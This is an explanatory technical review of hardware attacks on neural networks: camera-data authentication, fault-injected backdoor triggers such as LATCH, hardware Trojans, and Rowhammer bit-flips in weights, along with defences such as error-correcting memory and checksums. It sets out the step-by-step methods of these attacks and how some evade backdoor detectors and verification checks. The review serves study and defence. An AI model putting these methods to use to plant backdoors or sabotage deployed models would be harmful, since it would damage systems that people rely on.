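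Authentication removes the advantage of a sparse attack, because changing one bit is as likely to be detected as changing a million. Filters and adversarial training work only against some kinds and sizes of change.

Camera standards have begun to include authentication. According to MIPI Alliance's *MIPI CSE*, the first version of the alliance's extensions for camera data offered a checksum, a frame counter and a check for missing data. These detect accidental errors, but a checksum uses no secret key, so an attacker who can write chosen values on the line can also write a matching checksum. Version 2.0, from April 2024, added authentication and optional encryption. It is one of four specifications, described in the alliance's *MIPI Camera Security Framework*, that protect the data from the sensor chip to the processor chip. The framework was written first for the long cables in cars, but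 other products can use it.

The fourth specification, which protects the commands that the processor sends to the camera, followed in December 2025. In *What's New in MIPI Security*, the MIPI Alliance announced further updates for 2026 that would let a secure camera start faster. Only alliance members can read the specifications. Synopsys' *Securing Camera Data* introduces a product that chip designers can use to build version 2.0 into their chips, but it is unclear how many cameras in use authenticate their images.

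Requirements for car makers are less advanced. *Overview of security problems for CMOS Image Sensors for Automotive* (Ideguchi, 2025), a presentation from the Japanese research institute AIST, lists the attack by Oyama and colleagues as a threat to sensors that don't authenticate their data. AIST wanted to write common security requirements for these sensors, but had not yet decided whether they should assume an attacker with physical access.

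### What authentication leaves open

The MIPI framework lets developers protect all, part or none of each frame, so they can save power and processing time by protecting less. Partial protection is much weaker against sparse changes than against large ones. Suppose a camera authenticates half of its rows. A change to two random pixels in different rows will miss the protected half about a quarter of the time, while a pattern spread over 50 random rows will almost certainly hit a protected one. An attacker who knows which rows are unprotected can always change only those.

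Even full protection starts only when the sensor computes the code. If the pixel values are already wrong by then, the sensor authenticates the wrong picture and the processor accepts it. The power-supply attack works this way, as does the electromagnetic attack in *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), which produces coloured artefacts in the sensor's analogue circuits without triggering the usual digital checks. These attacks need a different defence, such as the power-supply filter that *CamPI* suggests.

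The same limit applies to signatures on finished video. *ONVIF media signing add-on for IP security products* reports a release candidate for a standard way to sign footage from security cameras. A signature can reveal that somebody altered the footage afterwards, but not that a fault changed the picture before the camera signed it.

Authentication also can't restore a corrupted image. If radio interference corrupts the data, the processor can reject the image, but it then has no current one to use. An attacker who repeats the interference can still leave the system without usable images, although the system can detect the problem and slow the car or warn the driver.

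The protection ends once the processor has checked the code. As with a filter, a fault can still change the picture afterwards, while the device stores it or copies it for the network.

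## An electromagnetic pulse while the image is being copied

Small devices often copy the image from one place in memory to another before the network reads it, and a fault during the copying can change a single pixel. Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues caused such faults on an ARM Cortex-M4, a common microcontroller processor, in *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (2026). They used electromagnetic pulses and voltage glitches, neither of which requires opening the chip. Their attack, LATCH, does part of what Dumont and colleagues proposed, because one physical fault changes one chosen input value. But it works only on a network that somebody has already tampered with.

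### What the fault does to a pixel

Hommes and colleagues first measured which data changes a fault reliably causes, then prepared a network that responds to one of those changes. In most physical attacks on neural networks, attackers instead inject faults and then look for wrong answers.

The copy routine goes through the image in order, one byte at a time. It loads each byte into a register, a small storage slot inside the processor, and then stores the register's contents at the new address. The timing of a pulse therefore determines which pixel changes. A pulse during the load or the store set the pixel to 0. If the processor had skipped the load, the register would still have held the previous pixel's value, so the pulse must have corrupted the register.

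The researchers had added idle instructions between the load and the store. A pulse there set the pixel to 191, which is one byte of the two-byte code for an idle instruction. They suspect that the code leaked into the register while the processor was fetching it. When they replaced one idle instruction with a different instruction that also changes nothing, the pixel usually took the value of the last byte of a memory address. They also tried voltage glitches on a second board. These were less precise, but one timing repeatedly changed the same pixel from 0 to 87.

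Each of these faults replaces a whole byte. A single fault that turns a black pixel into 191 (10111111 in binary) changes seven bits. For this kind of attack, the ℓ0 distance therefore measures the attacker's effort better than the bit distance.

### Preparing the network

For the input version of the attack, the researchers chose the 201st of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image, which is near the left edge and normally black. They planted a backdoor by adding the trigger to 10% of the training images and labelling those images "7". The trained network outputs "7" when this pixel is brighter than 83, so values of 87 and 191 both activate the backdoor.

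The attack on a real chip has two steps, and the researchers measured the success rate of each. The fault success rate is the share of attempts that cause the intended data change. Attempts that do nothing, crash the chip or change something else count as failures. The backdoor success rate is the share of successful faults that lead to the chosen label. Multiplying the two rates gives the chance that a single attempt works.

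The prepared network classified 99.3% of unaltered MNIST images correctly and gave the chosen label for 99.7% of images that contained the trigger. On the chip, electromagnetic pulses caused the intended fault in 34.3% of attempts and voltage glitches in 32.2%. Every successful fault produced a "7", so the attack worked in about one attempt in three. If attempts are independent and the attacker gets one per image, an electromagnetic attack has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in five images and a 0.5% chance of succeeding on all five.

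LATCH can also change a value inside the network. A convolutional layer multiplies and adds many numbers, and a fault during this work can set one of the layer's output values to 127, the highest value that a signed 8-bit integer can hold. These are the results for the networks with backdoors planted during training:

| Altered value | Accuracy without a fault | Backdoor success given the trigger | Fault success, electromagnetic | Fault success, voltage |
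|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, input pixel | 99.3% | 99.7% | 34.3% | 32.2% |
| MNIST, first convolutional layer | 99.4% | 100% | 20.2% | 99.9% |
| MNIST, second convolutional layer | 99.4% | 100% | 17.8% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, input pixel | 80.0% | 95.3% | not given | not given |
| CIFAR-10, second convolutional layer | 84.4% | 100% | 5.8% | 100% |

Voltage glitches failed two times out of three on the input pixel but almost never inside the network. The paper doesn't explain the difference. An electromagnetic attack on the CIFAR-10 network has a 5.8% success rate, so it takes about 17 attempts on average to succeed.

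An attacker who can't influence the training can edit the finished weights instead. Hommes and colleagues did this on MNIST by connecting one value in the second convolutional layer to the score for "7" through a chain of weights set to their maximum. The edited network was 97.4% accurate, about two points below the networks with trained backdoors. They then aimed the pulse at a single multiply-and-add instruction in the optimised convolution code. 13% of attempts succeeded, and in 76% of cases the first success came within ten attempts, which is about what independent attempts at that rate would give.

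### The same fault in an ordinary network

LATCH shows that a physical fault can alter a chosen input value, but it also reports that its single-byte faults did not change the behaviour of networks without the backdoor.

This is unsurprising on MNIST. Deng and colleagues proved that on one small network, 67 of 100 digits keep their label no matter how an attacker changes any five pixels. LATCH changed only one pixel, which wasn't chosen for its influence on an ordinary network. CIFAR-10 would be a better test, since changing one pixel can fool an undefended network on about 30% of images. But there is no physical fault rate for the CIFAR-10 pixel, and the researchers didn't search for pixels where their faults would fool an ordinary network.

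That search would be easy. If a fault can replace one input value with either 0 or 191, the attacker has to solve

find i and v with M(x′) ≠ M(x), where x′ᵢ = v, v ∈ {0, 191}, and x′ⱼ = xⱼ for every j ≠ i

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and each can be replaced with 0 or 191, so there are at most 6,144 altered images to test, a quarter of the number of single bit-flips. In the earlier example, the margin is 0.4, a value is 90 and each step upwards lowers the margin by 0.004. Replacing the value with 191 moves it up 101 steps and lowers the margin by 0.404, just enough to change the label. Replacing it with 0 raises the margin by 0.36. An attacker may not be able to produce 191, because it came from idle instructions that the researchers had added to the copy routine.

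Neither group has both found a damaging one-bit change for an ordinary network and injected it. Dumont and colleagues found damaging changes in simulation but didn't inject them. Hommes and colleagues injected a change, but it does damage only because they had trained the network to respond to it.

The researchers also had more control over the device than most attackers would, because they added a signal to its software that marked the start of the operation they wanted to disturb. They think the attack would be harder but still feasible without this signal. They suggest recognising the right moment from a pattern in the device's electrical activity, but leave this to future work. The attacker also needs a board with the same chip to practise on. The researchers studied only single faults that change one value, although they also observed faults that corrupted several bytes.

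The camera-line backdoors of Oyama and colleagues also require a tampered network, but their trigger covers thousands of raw pixels instead of one byte. In *FooBaR*, by Breier, Hou and colleagues (2021), faults plant the backdoor instead of triggering it. The attacker injects them while the network is being trained and later activates the backdoor with specially computed inputs. The attack needs no faults after training, but the attacker must be able to feed those inputs to the device.

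### Finding the backdoor, or the fault

Hommes and colleagues tried four published methods of detecting backdoors. All four detected the pixel backdoor on MNIST, and three detected it on CIFAR-10. When the trigger was in the first convolutional layer, three methods detected it on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10. When it was in the second layer, one method detected it on MNIST and none on CIFAR-10. The pixel backdoor, which is the version of LATCH most like a sparse adversarial example, was the easiest to detect.

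One of the methods, Neural Cleanse, searches for the smallest input change that makes the network assign every image to a given class, and repeats this for each class. If one class needs an unusually small change, the network probably has a backdoor. On the MNIST network with the pixel backdoor, the search found the exact pixel. A trigger inside the network may have no small equivalent in the input, so this kind of search can miss it.

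Another method, STRIP, blends each incoming image with other images and raises an alarm if the label rarely changes. It missed all the backdoors inside the networks. When the researchers injected the fault during STRIP's checks, so that the trigger was present, it detected the backdoor almost perfectly but also rejected nearly every harmless image.

A device can also check for the fault as it copies the image. The researchers wrote a copy routine that loads each pixel twice, adds a different random number each time, subtracts it and compares the two results. It then stores the pixel, reads it back and compares once more. They fired 500 pulses while this routine ran. The check raised an alarm for 21.4% of the pulses, and none caused an undetected fault. Two well-timed faults could defeat the check, but their equipment could not deliver full-strength pulses close enough together.

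The protection covers only the copying. If a laser has already changed the pixel in SRAM, both loads read the same wrong value, so the comparison succeeds. Protecting the convolution in a similar way adds a lot of computation, because it replaces one instruction with ten in the code that runs most often.

### Building the change into the chip

Someone who helps design or manufacture a chip can add a hardware Trojan instead of injecting faults. This hidden circuit stays inactive until a particular condition occurs, then changes the chip's behaviour. The attacker doesn't have to time a pulse, but does have to keep the circuit small enough to escape notice.

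Clements and Lao (2018), in *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks*, used a sparse attack to keep it small. They chose JSMA because it is designed to change as few values as possible, and fewer changes should need less extra hardware. Their method works as follows:

1. Choose an image that will activate the Trojan, and run the network on it up to a chosen layer.
2. Treat that layer's values as the input to the remaining layers, and use JSMA to find a few values whose alteration changes the label.
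3. Design a circuit that recognises the network's internal state for this image and makes those alterations.

They adapted JSMA's scoring formula for this purpose. For a chosen wrong label, a value ranks highly if changing it lowers the current label's score, raises the chosen label's score and keeps the other labels' scores low. The attacker can adjust how much each of these three effects counts.

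Clements and Lao tested the method in software on two seven-layer networks and did not build a circuit. The table converts their percentages into approximate numbers of altered values, for Trojans that react to one ordinary test image:

| Altered layer | MNIST, any wrong label | MNIST, chosen label | CIFAR-10, any wrong label | CIFAR-10, chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 27 | 28 | 81 | 98 |
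| Second | 25 | 19 | 216 | 266 |
| Fifth | 2 | 23 | 2 | 9 |
| Sixth | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

At least 97% of these attacks succeeded, and the Trojans changed no predictions on the rest of the test images. On MNIST, the attack altered more second-layer values when any wrong label counted as success than when it had to produce a chosen one. The smallest set of changes that produces any wrong label can't be larger than the smallest set that produces a chosen one, so the search probably missed some smaller sets.

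Near the end of the network, one or two well-chosen changes can therefore be enough, even though hidden layers tolerate many random faults. As with pixels, the permitted range of values matters. To get a chosen label with random noise as the activating image, Clements and Lao had to alter about five values in the fifth layer of an MNIST network with ReLU units, whose outputs have no upper limit. With hyperbolic tangent units, whose outputs stay between −1 and 1, they had to alter about 89.

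As a defence, they suggest combining adversarial training with tests of the finished chip. If training makes the network more robust, the Trojan has to alter more values, and its circuit may become large enough to detect. They had not yet tested this idea.

### Replacing the image or adding noise to it

A Trojan can also change the input. *A Stealthy Hardware Trojan Exploiting the Architectural Vulnerability of Deep Learning Architectures* (Odetola, Mohammed and Hasan, 2019) describes one that is triggered by an unusually high or low value in one of the network's layers and then replaces the whole of the next image with a stored one. This attack isn't sparse in the ℓ0 sense, since every pixel can change. In a test with 1,000 images, the Trojan activated 20 times. Adding it to the original design increased the number of basic logic blocks used on the chip by up to about 2%. Odetola and colleagues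 don't report how often the replacement led to a wrong label.

Sadi, Talukder and colleagues (2021), in *Attacking Deep Learning AI Hardware with Universal Adversarial Perturbation*, proposed mixing a fixed noise pattern into every image inside an accelerator, a chip specialised for running neural networks. The attacker stores the pattern on the device and activates the attack with malware or a Trojan. Adding the noise to the image directly would take about 150,000 extra additions on the main processor, which might attract attention. They avoid this by using a property of convolution, the weighted sum that the first layer computes:

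f ∗ (x + n) = f ∗ x + f ∗ n

Here f is the layer's filter, x is the image and n is the noise. The attack places each row of noise next to the matching row of the image in memory, repeats each row of the filter, and makes the filter move down two rows at a time instead of one. The accelerator then does the addition as part of its normal computation.

For example, suppose a filter has the weights 2 and 3, two image values are 10 and 20, and the noise values are 1 and −1. Adding the noise first gives 2 × 11 + 3 × 19 = 79. Interleaving the rows gives 10, 1, 20 and −1, and the filter with each weight repeated gives 2 × 10 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 20 + 3 × (−1), which is also 79. The network computes the same result as if the noise had been added to the image, but the image values in memory never change.

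The noise is dense but weak, at most 5% of the images' maximum value. A single pattern changed the labels of 90.8% of 50,000 ImageNet pictures with AlexNet, 88.9% with VGG-16, 85.3% with GoogLeNet and 84.2% with ResNet-50. Sadi and colleagues measured these rates in ordinary software and tested the interleaving in a simulation of the processor and accelerator, but they did not attack a physical chip.

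An attacker who controls how the accelerator reads its input gains little from sparsity. The whole pattern fits in about 74 kilobytes and works on most images, so the attacker doesn't need to search each image for a few sensitive pixels.

### Trojans that change the final scores

The last layer is an even simpler target because raising one score far enough always changes the label. In *HAMLOCK*, Amgain, Lobo and colleagues (2025) split this attack between the network and the chip. They adjust up to three neurons to respond strongly to a 3-by-3 pattern of pixels. A Trojan in the chip checks only the sign or exponent bits of those neurons' outputs and, if it detects the pattern, raises the exponent of the chosen class's score.

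Without the Trojan, the adjusted network gave the chosen label to at most 0.6% of images with the pattern. With it, the version that uses one neuron succeeded every time on all four datasets. LATCH also needs both a tampered network and a change in the hardware, but its hardware fault activates the backdoor. Here, the network detects the trigger and the hardware changes the answer. Amgain and colleagues did not manufacture the circuit, but they generated a design for it and estimated that the Trojan would take up as little as 0.01% of the chip's area.

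In *FINN-Tro*, Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut (2026) ran a Trojan on a real chip without changing the trained network. They altered FINN, an open-source program that turns a network into a circuit for an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable logic. The Trojan counts images and, in its most damaging version, adds 255 to the score of one class from the fifth image onwards. On MNIST the network had classified 92.96% of images correctly, and with the Trojan it managed only 10.12%. On CIFAR-10 its accuracy dropped from 84.19% to 10%. Both results are about the same as guessing. FINN's own check missed the Trojan because it tests one input and then resets the circuit, so the counter never reaches five.

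In *Evil from Within*, Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2023) also used a real FPGA, but their Trojan replaces 30 of the network's weights as the accelerator loads them. This made the network misread 78.15% of the stop signs that carried a trigger.

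## Bit-flips in model weights as the alternative target

An attacker who can flip bits can target the model's weights instead of the input image. A device receives a new image for every answer but uses the same weights each time, so one lasting fault in a weight can affect thousands of answers. Suppose an attacker needs one flip per image to fool a network through its input, but 13 flips in the weights make the whole network useless. Attacking the weights then takes fewer faults once the attacker wants to fool the network on more than 13 images.

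Flipping a bit in a weight also affects more of the image than flipping a bit in a pixel, because the first layer of an image network slides small filters across the whole image. On a CIFAR-10 image, a flipped bit in one weight of a 3-by-3 filter changes that filter's output at up to 1,024 positions, while a flipped bit in a pixel changes it at no more than nine. However, the damage from a flipped weight bit is hard to confine to one image.

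### The smallest change to the weights

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Fault Sneaking Attack*, tried to confine it. Their attacker has R images and wants the network to give chosen wrong labels to the first S of them while still labelling the rest correctly. With ℓ0 as the measure of change, the problem is

minimise ‖δ‖₀ over δ, subject to M(xᵢ; θ + δ) = tᵢ for i = 1 to S, and M(xᵢ; θ + δ) = lᵢ for i = S + 1 to R

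Here θ is the list of the network's parameters, δ is the change to them, tᵢ is the wrong label that the attacker wants for image xᵢ, and lᵢ is the correct label. This attack changes the network and leaves the images fixed. The second set of conditions has no counterpart in an input attack, because altering one image never affects the network's answer for another.

Zhao and colleagues replace each condition with a penalty that falls to zero once the network meets it. Their method then alternates between adjusting the parameters to reduce the penalties and setting small changes to zero. The second step keeps a change only if its square is greater than 2/ρ, where ρ controls how closely the two steps must agree. If ρ is 200, for example, the method discards changes smaller than 0.1.

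The altered networks lost 0.8 percentage points of accuracy on MNIST and 1.0 on CIFAR, compared with 3.86 and 2.35 for an earlier method for the same task. But the researchers could make one network mislabel only about ten images this way. They also counted changed parameters rather than flipped bits, and let the attacker give each parameter any valid value. Changing a 32-bit parameter can take up to 32 flips, so a small ℓ0 distance doesn't guarantee a small bit distance, just as with pixels.

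### Thirteen bits out of 93 million

Also in 2019, Rakin, He and Fan, in *Bit-Flip Attack*, counted bits and made no attempt to hide the damage. Their attacker wants to ruin a network with 8-bit weights:

maximise the loss of B′ over B′, subject to d(B, B′) ≤ N

B is the string of all the weight bits, B′ is the altered string, d is the bit distance between them and N is the budget. The attacker measures the loss on a small sample of images by comparing the altered network's answers with the original network's, so they don't need the correct labels.

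A ResNet-18 for ImageNet has 93,516,096 weight bits, which form about 7 × 10⁹³ different sets of 13. Rakin and colleagues avoid trying them all with a progressive search:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every bit. This is the gradient for the weight multiplied by the bit's value, which is −128 steps for the top bit and 64 down to 1 for the others.
2. In each layer, flip the bit with the largest gradient if this should raise the loss. Measure the actual loss, then flip the bit back.
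3. Compare the layers and permanently flip the bit that raised the loss the most.
4. Repeat with new gradients until the network does no better than guessing.

The gradient only nominates one candidate per layer, and a real test decides between them, much as GRS tests each pixel swap before accepting it. The table gives the median number of flips from five runs on each ImageNet network:

| Network | Weight bits | Accuracy before the attack | Flips needed to bring it below 0.2% |
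|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 489 million | 56.1% | 17 |
| ResNet-18 | 94 million | 69.5% | 13 |
| ResNet-34 | 174 million | 73.1% | 11 |
| ResNet-50 | 204 million | 75.8% | 11 |

The paper's best-known result is that flipping 13 bits lowered ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, which is no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. The 69.8% was measured before the weights were converted to 8 bits. Flipping 100 random bits lowered accuracy by less than one point, so nearly all the damage comes from choosing the right bits. The researchers flipped the bits in software, not in physical memory.

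Bit-flips in early layers did more damage. On a VGG16 network for CIFAR-10, 20 flips in the first layer reduced accuracy to about 10%, the same as guessing, while 20 flips in the last layer left it at 84.61%. Rakin and colleagues attribute this to errors growing as they pass through later layers, which is also why a small change to the input can be so effective.

Weight attacks of this kind can't reduce accuracy to zero, because the same flips apply to every image and some of the resulting answers are right by chance. An attacker who alters each image separately can make nearly every answer wrong. Adversarial training doesn't protect against weight attacks. Rakin and colleagues trained a network with one weight bit flipped for each batch of images, but it was no more robust to their attack, since millions of other bits could still be flipped.

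### One flip and a trigger

Rakin and colleagues focused on 8-bit weights because 32-bit floating-point weights are too easy to attack. Flipping the top exponent bit of one random weight ruined a ResNet-18. In *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor with a single flip that changes the weight much less. Their attack, OneFlip, alters a last-layer weight that connects one neuron to the attacker's target class.

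In the OneFlip example, the flip doubles a weight from 0.75 to 1.5. On an ordinary image the neuron outputs 0.1, so its contribution to the class score rises from 0.075 to 0.15, which hardly matters. The attacker then computes a trigger, an image pattern that raises the neuron's output to 10. The contribution becomes 15, and the network outputs the attacker's chosen label. OneFlip chooses the flip first and fits the trigger to it, whereas earlier attacks usually started with a fixed trigger and needed roughly 10 to 100 flips to make the network respond to it.

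Across four image datasets, the triggers worked 99.6% of the time on average, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by an average of only 0.06%. But the flip is only part of the change, since in the example the trigger alone would raise the contribution from 0.075 to 7.5, and the flip doubles that. The attacker also has to get the trigger into the image. If the device takes its images from a camera, the attacker has to place the trigger in the scene or disturb the image as well as the weight, which is the problem Dumont and colleagues wanted to solve with faults.

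### Flipping bits without knowing the weights

Both attacks require the exact weights. Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, describe an attack called CoarseHammer that needs only the network's architecture. It exploits the fact that 8-bit networks are rarely 8-bit throughout. They usually store their biases, the constants that neurons add to their weighted sums, as 32-bit integers. Flipping bit k of a bias changes it by

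s × 2ᵏ

where s is the size of one step. The top bit is worth more than two billion steps, compared with 128 for the top bit of an 8-bit weight. Many flips in a bias therefore do great damage whatever its value, and the attacker doesn't have to choose a particular bit.

In a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, one random flip in these high-precision values lowered accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, while one random flip in the 8-bit weights typically had no effect. In simulations with up to 32 flips, CoarseHammer reduced six small networks, mostly image classifiers, to guessing in at least 89.8% of runs. For four of the six, the median successful run needed two to four flips. Four language models fell to guessing on a multiple-choice test in at least 81.5% of runs with up to 64 flips. Other research from October 2026 also examines how hardware faults affect chatbots' answers.

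Abumandour and colleagues also used Rowhammer to run the attack on a real server. It took 24 to 32 seconds and reduced a ResNet-50's median accuracy from 96.1% to 13.4%, where guessing would give 11.2%. An 8-bit image contains no 32-bit values like those the attack changes, so an attacker who changes the input has no equally crude method.

### What memory permits

Rowhammer can flip a bit only where the memory has a vulnerable cell. If a fraction p of the cells are vulnerable and the attacker can choose between m pages of memory, the chance that at least one page has a vulnerable cell in one exact position is

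1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

One gibibyte of memory contains 262,144 pages of 4,096 bytes each. If only one cell in 100 million is vulnerable, the chance that at least one of those pages has a vulnerable cell at a given position is about 0.26%. Abumandour and colleagues estimate that CoarseHammer would still have at least a 94.8% chance of flipping a useful bit, because any of a large number of bits would work.

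In their server's memory, far more cells were vulnerable, about 37 per million. An attacker with a gibibyte to choose from could almost certainly find a vulnerable cell for any one target bit. But a page of 32,768 bits has more than one vulnerable cell on average, so the problem with this memory is unwanted flips.

Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ROBBIN*, measured how much this matters. They mapped the vulnerable cells in three DDR4 memory modules from different manufacturers and then retested OneFlip with all the flips that the memory would really produce. These are the results for a floating-point VGG-16 that originally classified 93.3% of CIFAR-10 images correctly:

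| Module | Pages with vulnerable cells | Success of OneFlip's backdoor | Accuracy on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (SK Hynix) | 7.1% | 77.3% | 75.2% |
| B (Micron) | 36.7% | 85.6% | 52.5% |
| C (Samsung) | 60.9% | 70.1% | 66.7% |

An attack that takes one flip on paper therefore does far more damage than its designers intended, and the owner would probably notice. ROBBIN, Roy and colleagues' own attack, treats the unwanted flips as part of the design. For each page of weights p and each page of memory i, it computes

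score(p, i) = Σ s(b) × V(b)

The sum runs over all bits in the page. s(b) estimates how strongly bit b affects the backdoor, and V(b) is 1 if the memory cell in that position can flip the bit's current value and 0 otherwise. Since several flips can interact, the attack then tests the 20 best memory pages for each page of weights and keeps the one that helps the backdoor most without lowering accuracy too much.

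On all three modules, ROBBIN's backdoor worked close to 90% of the time or better, and accuracy on ordinary images stayed above 83%. The attack used many flips, with 70 to 86 in an 8-bit ResNet-20, spread over 13 to 16 pages. For Rowhammer, the number of pages the attacker has to place and attack is a better measure of effort than the number of bits, because all the flips in a page happen together.

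However, the 90% overstates what the faults achieve, because much of the attack is an ordinary adversarial patch. The trigger is a patch of 10 by 10 pixels, almost 10% of a CIFAR-10 image, with a pattern computed to favour the chosen label. On ResNet-20, this patch alone fooled the undamaged network 62% of the time with 8-bit weights and 49% with floating-point weights. The flips on module B raised these rates to 95% and 90%.

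### Rowhammer against a stored image

None of these Rowhammer attacks changes an input. Cai, Zhang and Yao (2022) came closer by studying bit-flips in feature maps, the intermediate values a network computes from an image, but their attack flips the bits during training to plant a backdoor.

A rough calculation suggests that finding a suitable cell would not be the main obstacle. In Abumandour and colleagues' server, about half of the vulnerable cells could flip only from 0 to 1 and the rest only from 1 to 0, so the chance that the cell storing a given bit can make the flip the attacker wants is about 19 in a million. Any one of 19 different flips was enough to change the label of Dumont and colleagues' horse image, and a CIFAR-10 image of 3,072 bytes fits in one page. If vulnerable cells are evenly spread, about one page in 2,800 would work, or about 23 of the 65,536 pages the researchers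 had mapped.

Time is a bigger problem. Their attack used 32 pages and took at least 24 seconds, or at least 0.75 seconds per page. A camera recording ten frames per second would replace the image several times before the attacker finished one page. The attack would be more realistic against an image that waits in memory, such as one queued on a shared server. It would not work on the many small devices that have no DRAM.

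### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting memory stores a few extra bits with each block of data and uses them to find and repair errors. A common type can correct any single flipped bit in a block and detect any two. In the Nvidia graphics cards discussed here, one extra byte appears to protect each group of 16 bytes.

This kind of protection works best against the sparsest attacks. It would repair the single flip in the horse image, OneFlip's single flip in the weights, and the 13 flips in ResNet-18 unless two of those 13 fell in the same group. But it doesn't protect data that has already left memory. The electromagnetic pulses in LATCH corrupted a pixel in one of the processor's registers, and the memory would store the wrong value as if it were correct.

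Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) used Rowhammer on a graphics card for the first time and cut a network's accuracy from 80% to 0.1% with one bit-flip. Nvidia then recommended error correction, which can slow neural networks by up to 10%, according to the same study. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) defeated this protection. Earlier attacks on graphics cards had spent much of their time accessing decoy rows to divert the memory's built-in defence against Rowhammer. GPUThor accesses the rows next to its target far more often than the decoys and causes 500 to 23,500 times as many flips.

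With this many flips, some fall in the same group of 16 bytes. If a group has two flips, the memory detects them but can't repair them, and the card shuts down. Three flips can look exactly like a single error elsewhere in the group. The memory then flips a fourth bit, which was correct, and continues with four wrong bits.

Lin and colleagues attacked four memory banks on an RTX A6000 with error correction switched on. They caused 94 errors that the card detected but couldn't repair, and one that it missed. Programs on the card could keep using the corrupted data for about 10 milliseconds after a detected error, which was also long enough for an attack on computers without a certain memory protection. In both cases the researchers gained full control of the host computer by corrupting page tables, which record what memory each program may use.

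The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reported that this worked on four models of card with error correction enabled. The paper supports that only for the A6000, because the other three cards were in the cloud, where the researchers couldn't switch error correction on. GPUThor also caused no flips on the newer cards or the cards with other types of memory that they tried.

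Lin and colleagues did not attack a neural network, and their results don't suggest that an attacker could easily corrupt a chosen weight or pixel despite error correction. With error correction off, they found about 189,000 flips on the four cards, but only two 16-byte groups had three flips. A detected double flip would stop the network rather than produce a wrong label. But an attacker with full control of the computer can rewrite the weights or the image directly, and no longer needs to keep the number of changes small.

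### Checksums and reloading

Weights are easier to check than images because their correct values are known in advance. A device can compute a checksum when it loads the model and compare it with one computed later. A cryptographic hash would almost certainly detect even one wrong bit. An image has no such reference value unless the sensor supplies one, for instance as part of an authentication code.

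However, the device has to check often. If it checks once a minute and processes 30 images per second, it can misclassify up to 1,800 images before it detects the fault. Many schemes save time by checking only some of the parameters. Abumandour and colleagues describe one that protects the top bits of 8-bit weights and another that checks the layers a gradient search would select. Neither is designed to protect the biases that CoarseHammer attacks. Including the biases should add little overhead, because they make up less than 10% of the parameter bits in the six small networks.

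A checksum of the stored weights can also miss a temporary fault, such as one that a laser causes while the processor reads flash memory.

Rowhammer faults disappear when the device loads a fresh copy of the model. Reloading repairs the network but, as Roy and colleagues point out, also destroys the evidence, so an investigator who loads the model from disk to look for a backdoor will examine a clean copy. Roy and colleagues suggest never placing weights on vulnerable pages. On module B this reduced the backdoor's success to that of the trigger alone, but across the three modules it would make between 7.1% and 60.9% of the memory unavailable to the model.

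### Choosing between the image and the weights

The comparison depends on whether the fault changes the stored weight or only one reading of it:

| | Image in SRAM or DRAM | Stored weight in DRAM | Weight read from flash under a laser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest flips | One, for some images | One, to ruin some networks or to plant a backdoor | Five lowered MNIST accuracy from 92% to 39% |
| How long the fault lasts | Until the next image | Until the device reloads the model | One read |
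| Must the attacker know the image? | Usually | No | No |
| Timing | Before the first layer reads the pixel | Any time after the model loads | Exactly when the processor reads the weight |
| Traces | A wrong pixel, if the device saves that copy | Wrong bits in memory until the model reloads | None in the stored weights |

On a computer with DRAM, the weights are normally the better target. The attacker can spend half a minute inducing the faults, doesn't need to see the images, and benefits until the model reloads. The image is the better target mainly when the attacker wants one particular wrong answer and needs the network to behave normally before and after it. The image may also be the only practical target if the device checks its weights frequently but doesn't authenticate its images.

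On the small microcontrollers that Dumont and colleagues studied, a laser fault in flash lasts for only one read, so attacking the weights loses its main advantage, which is persistence. The input is therefore a competitive target on these devices if the attacker knows what the image will be and can hit the right cell.
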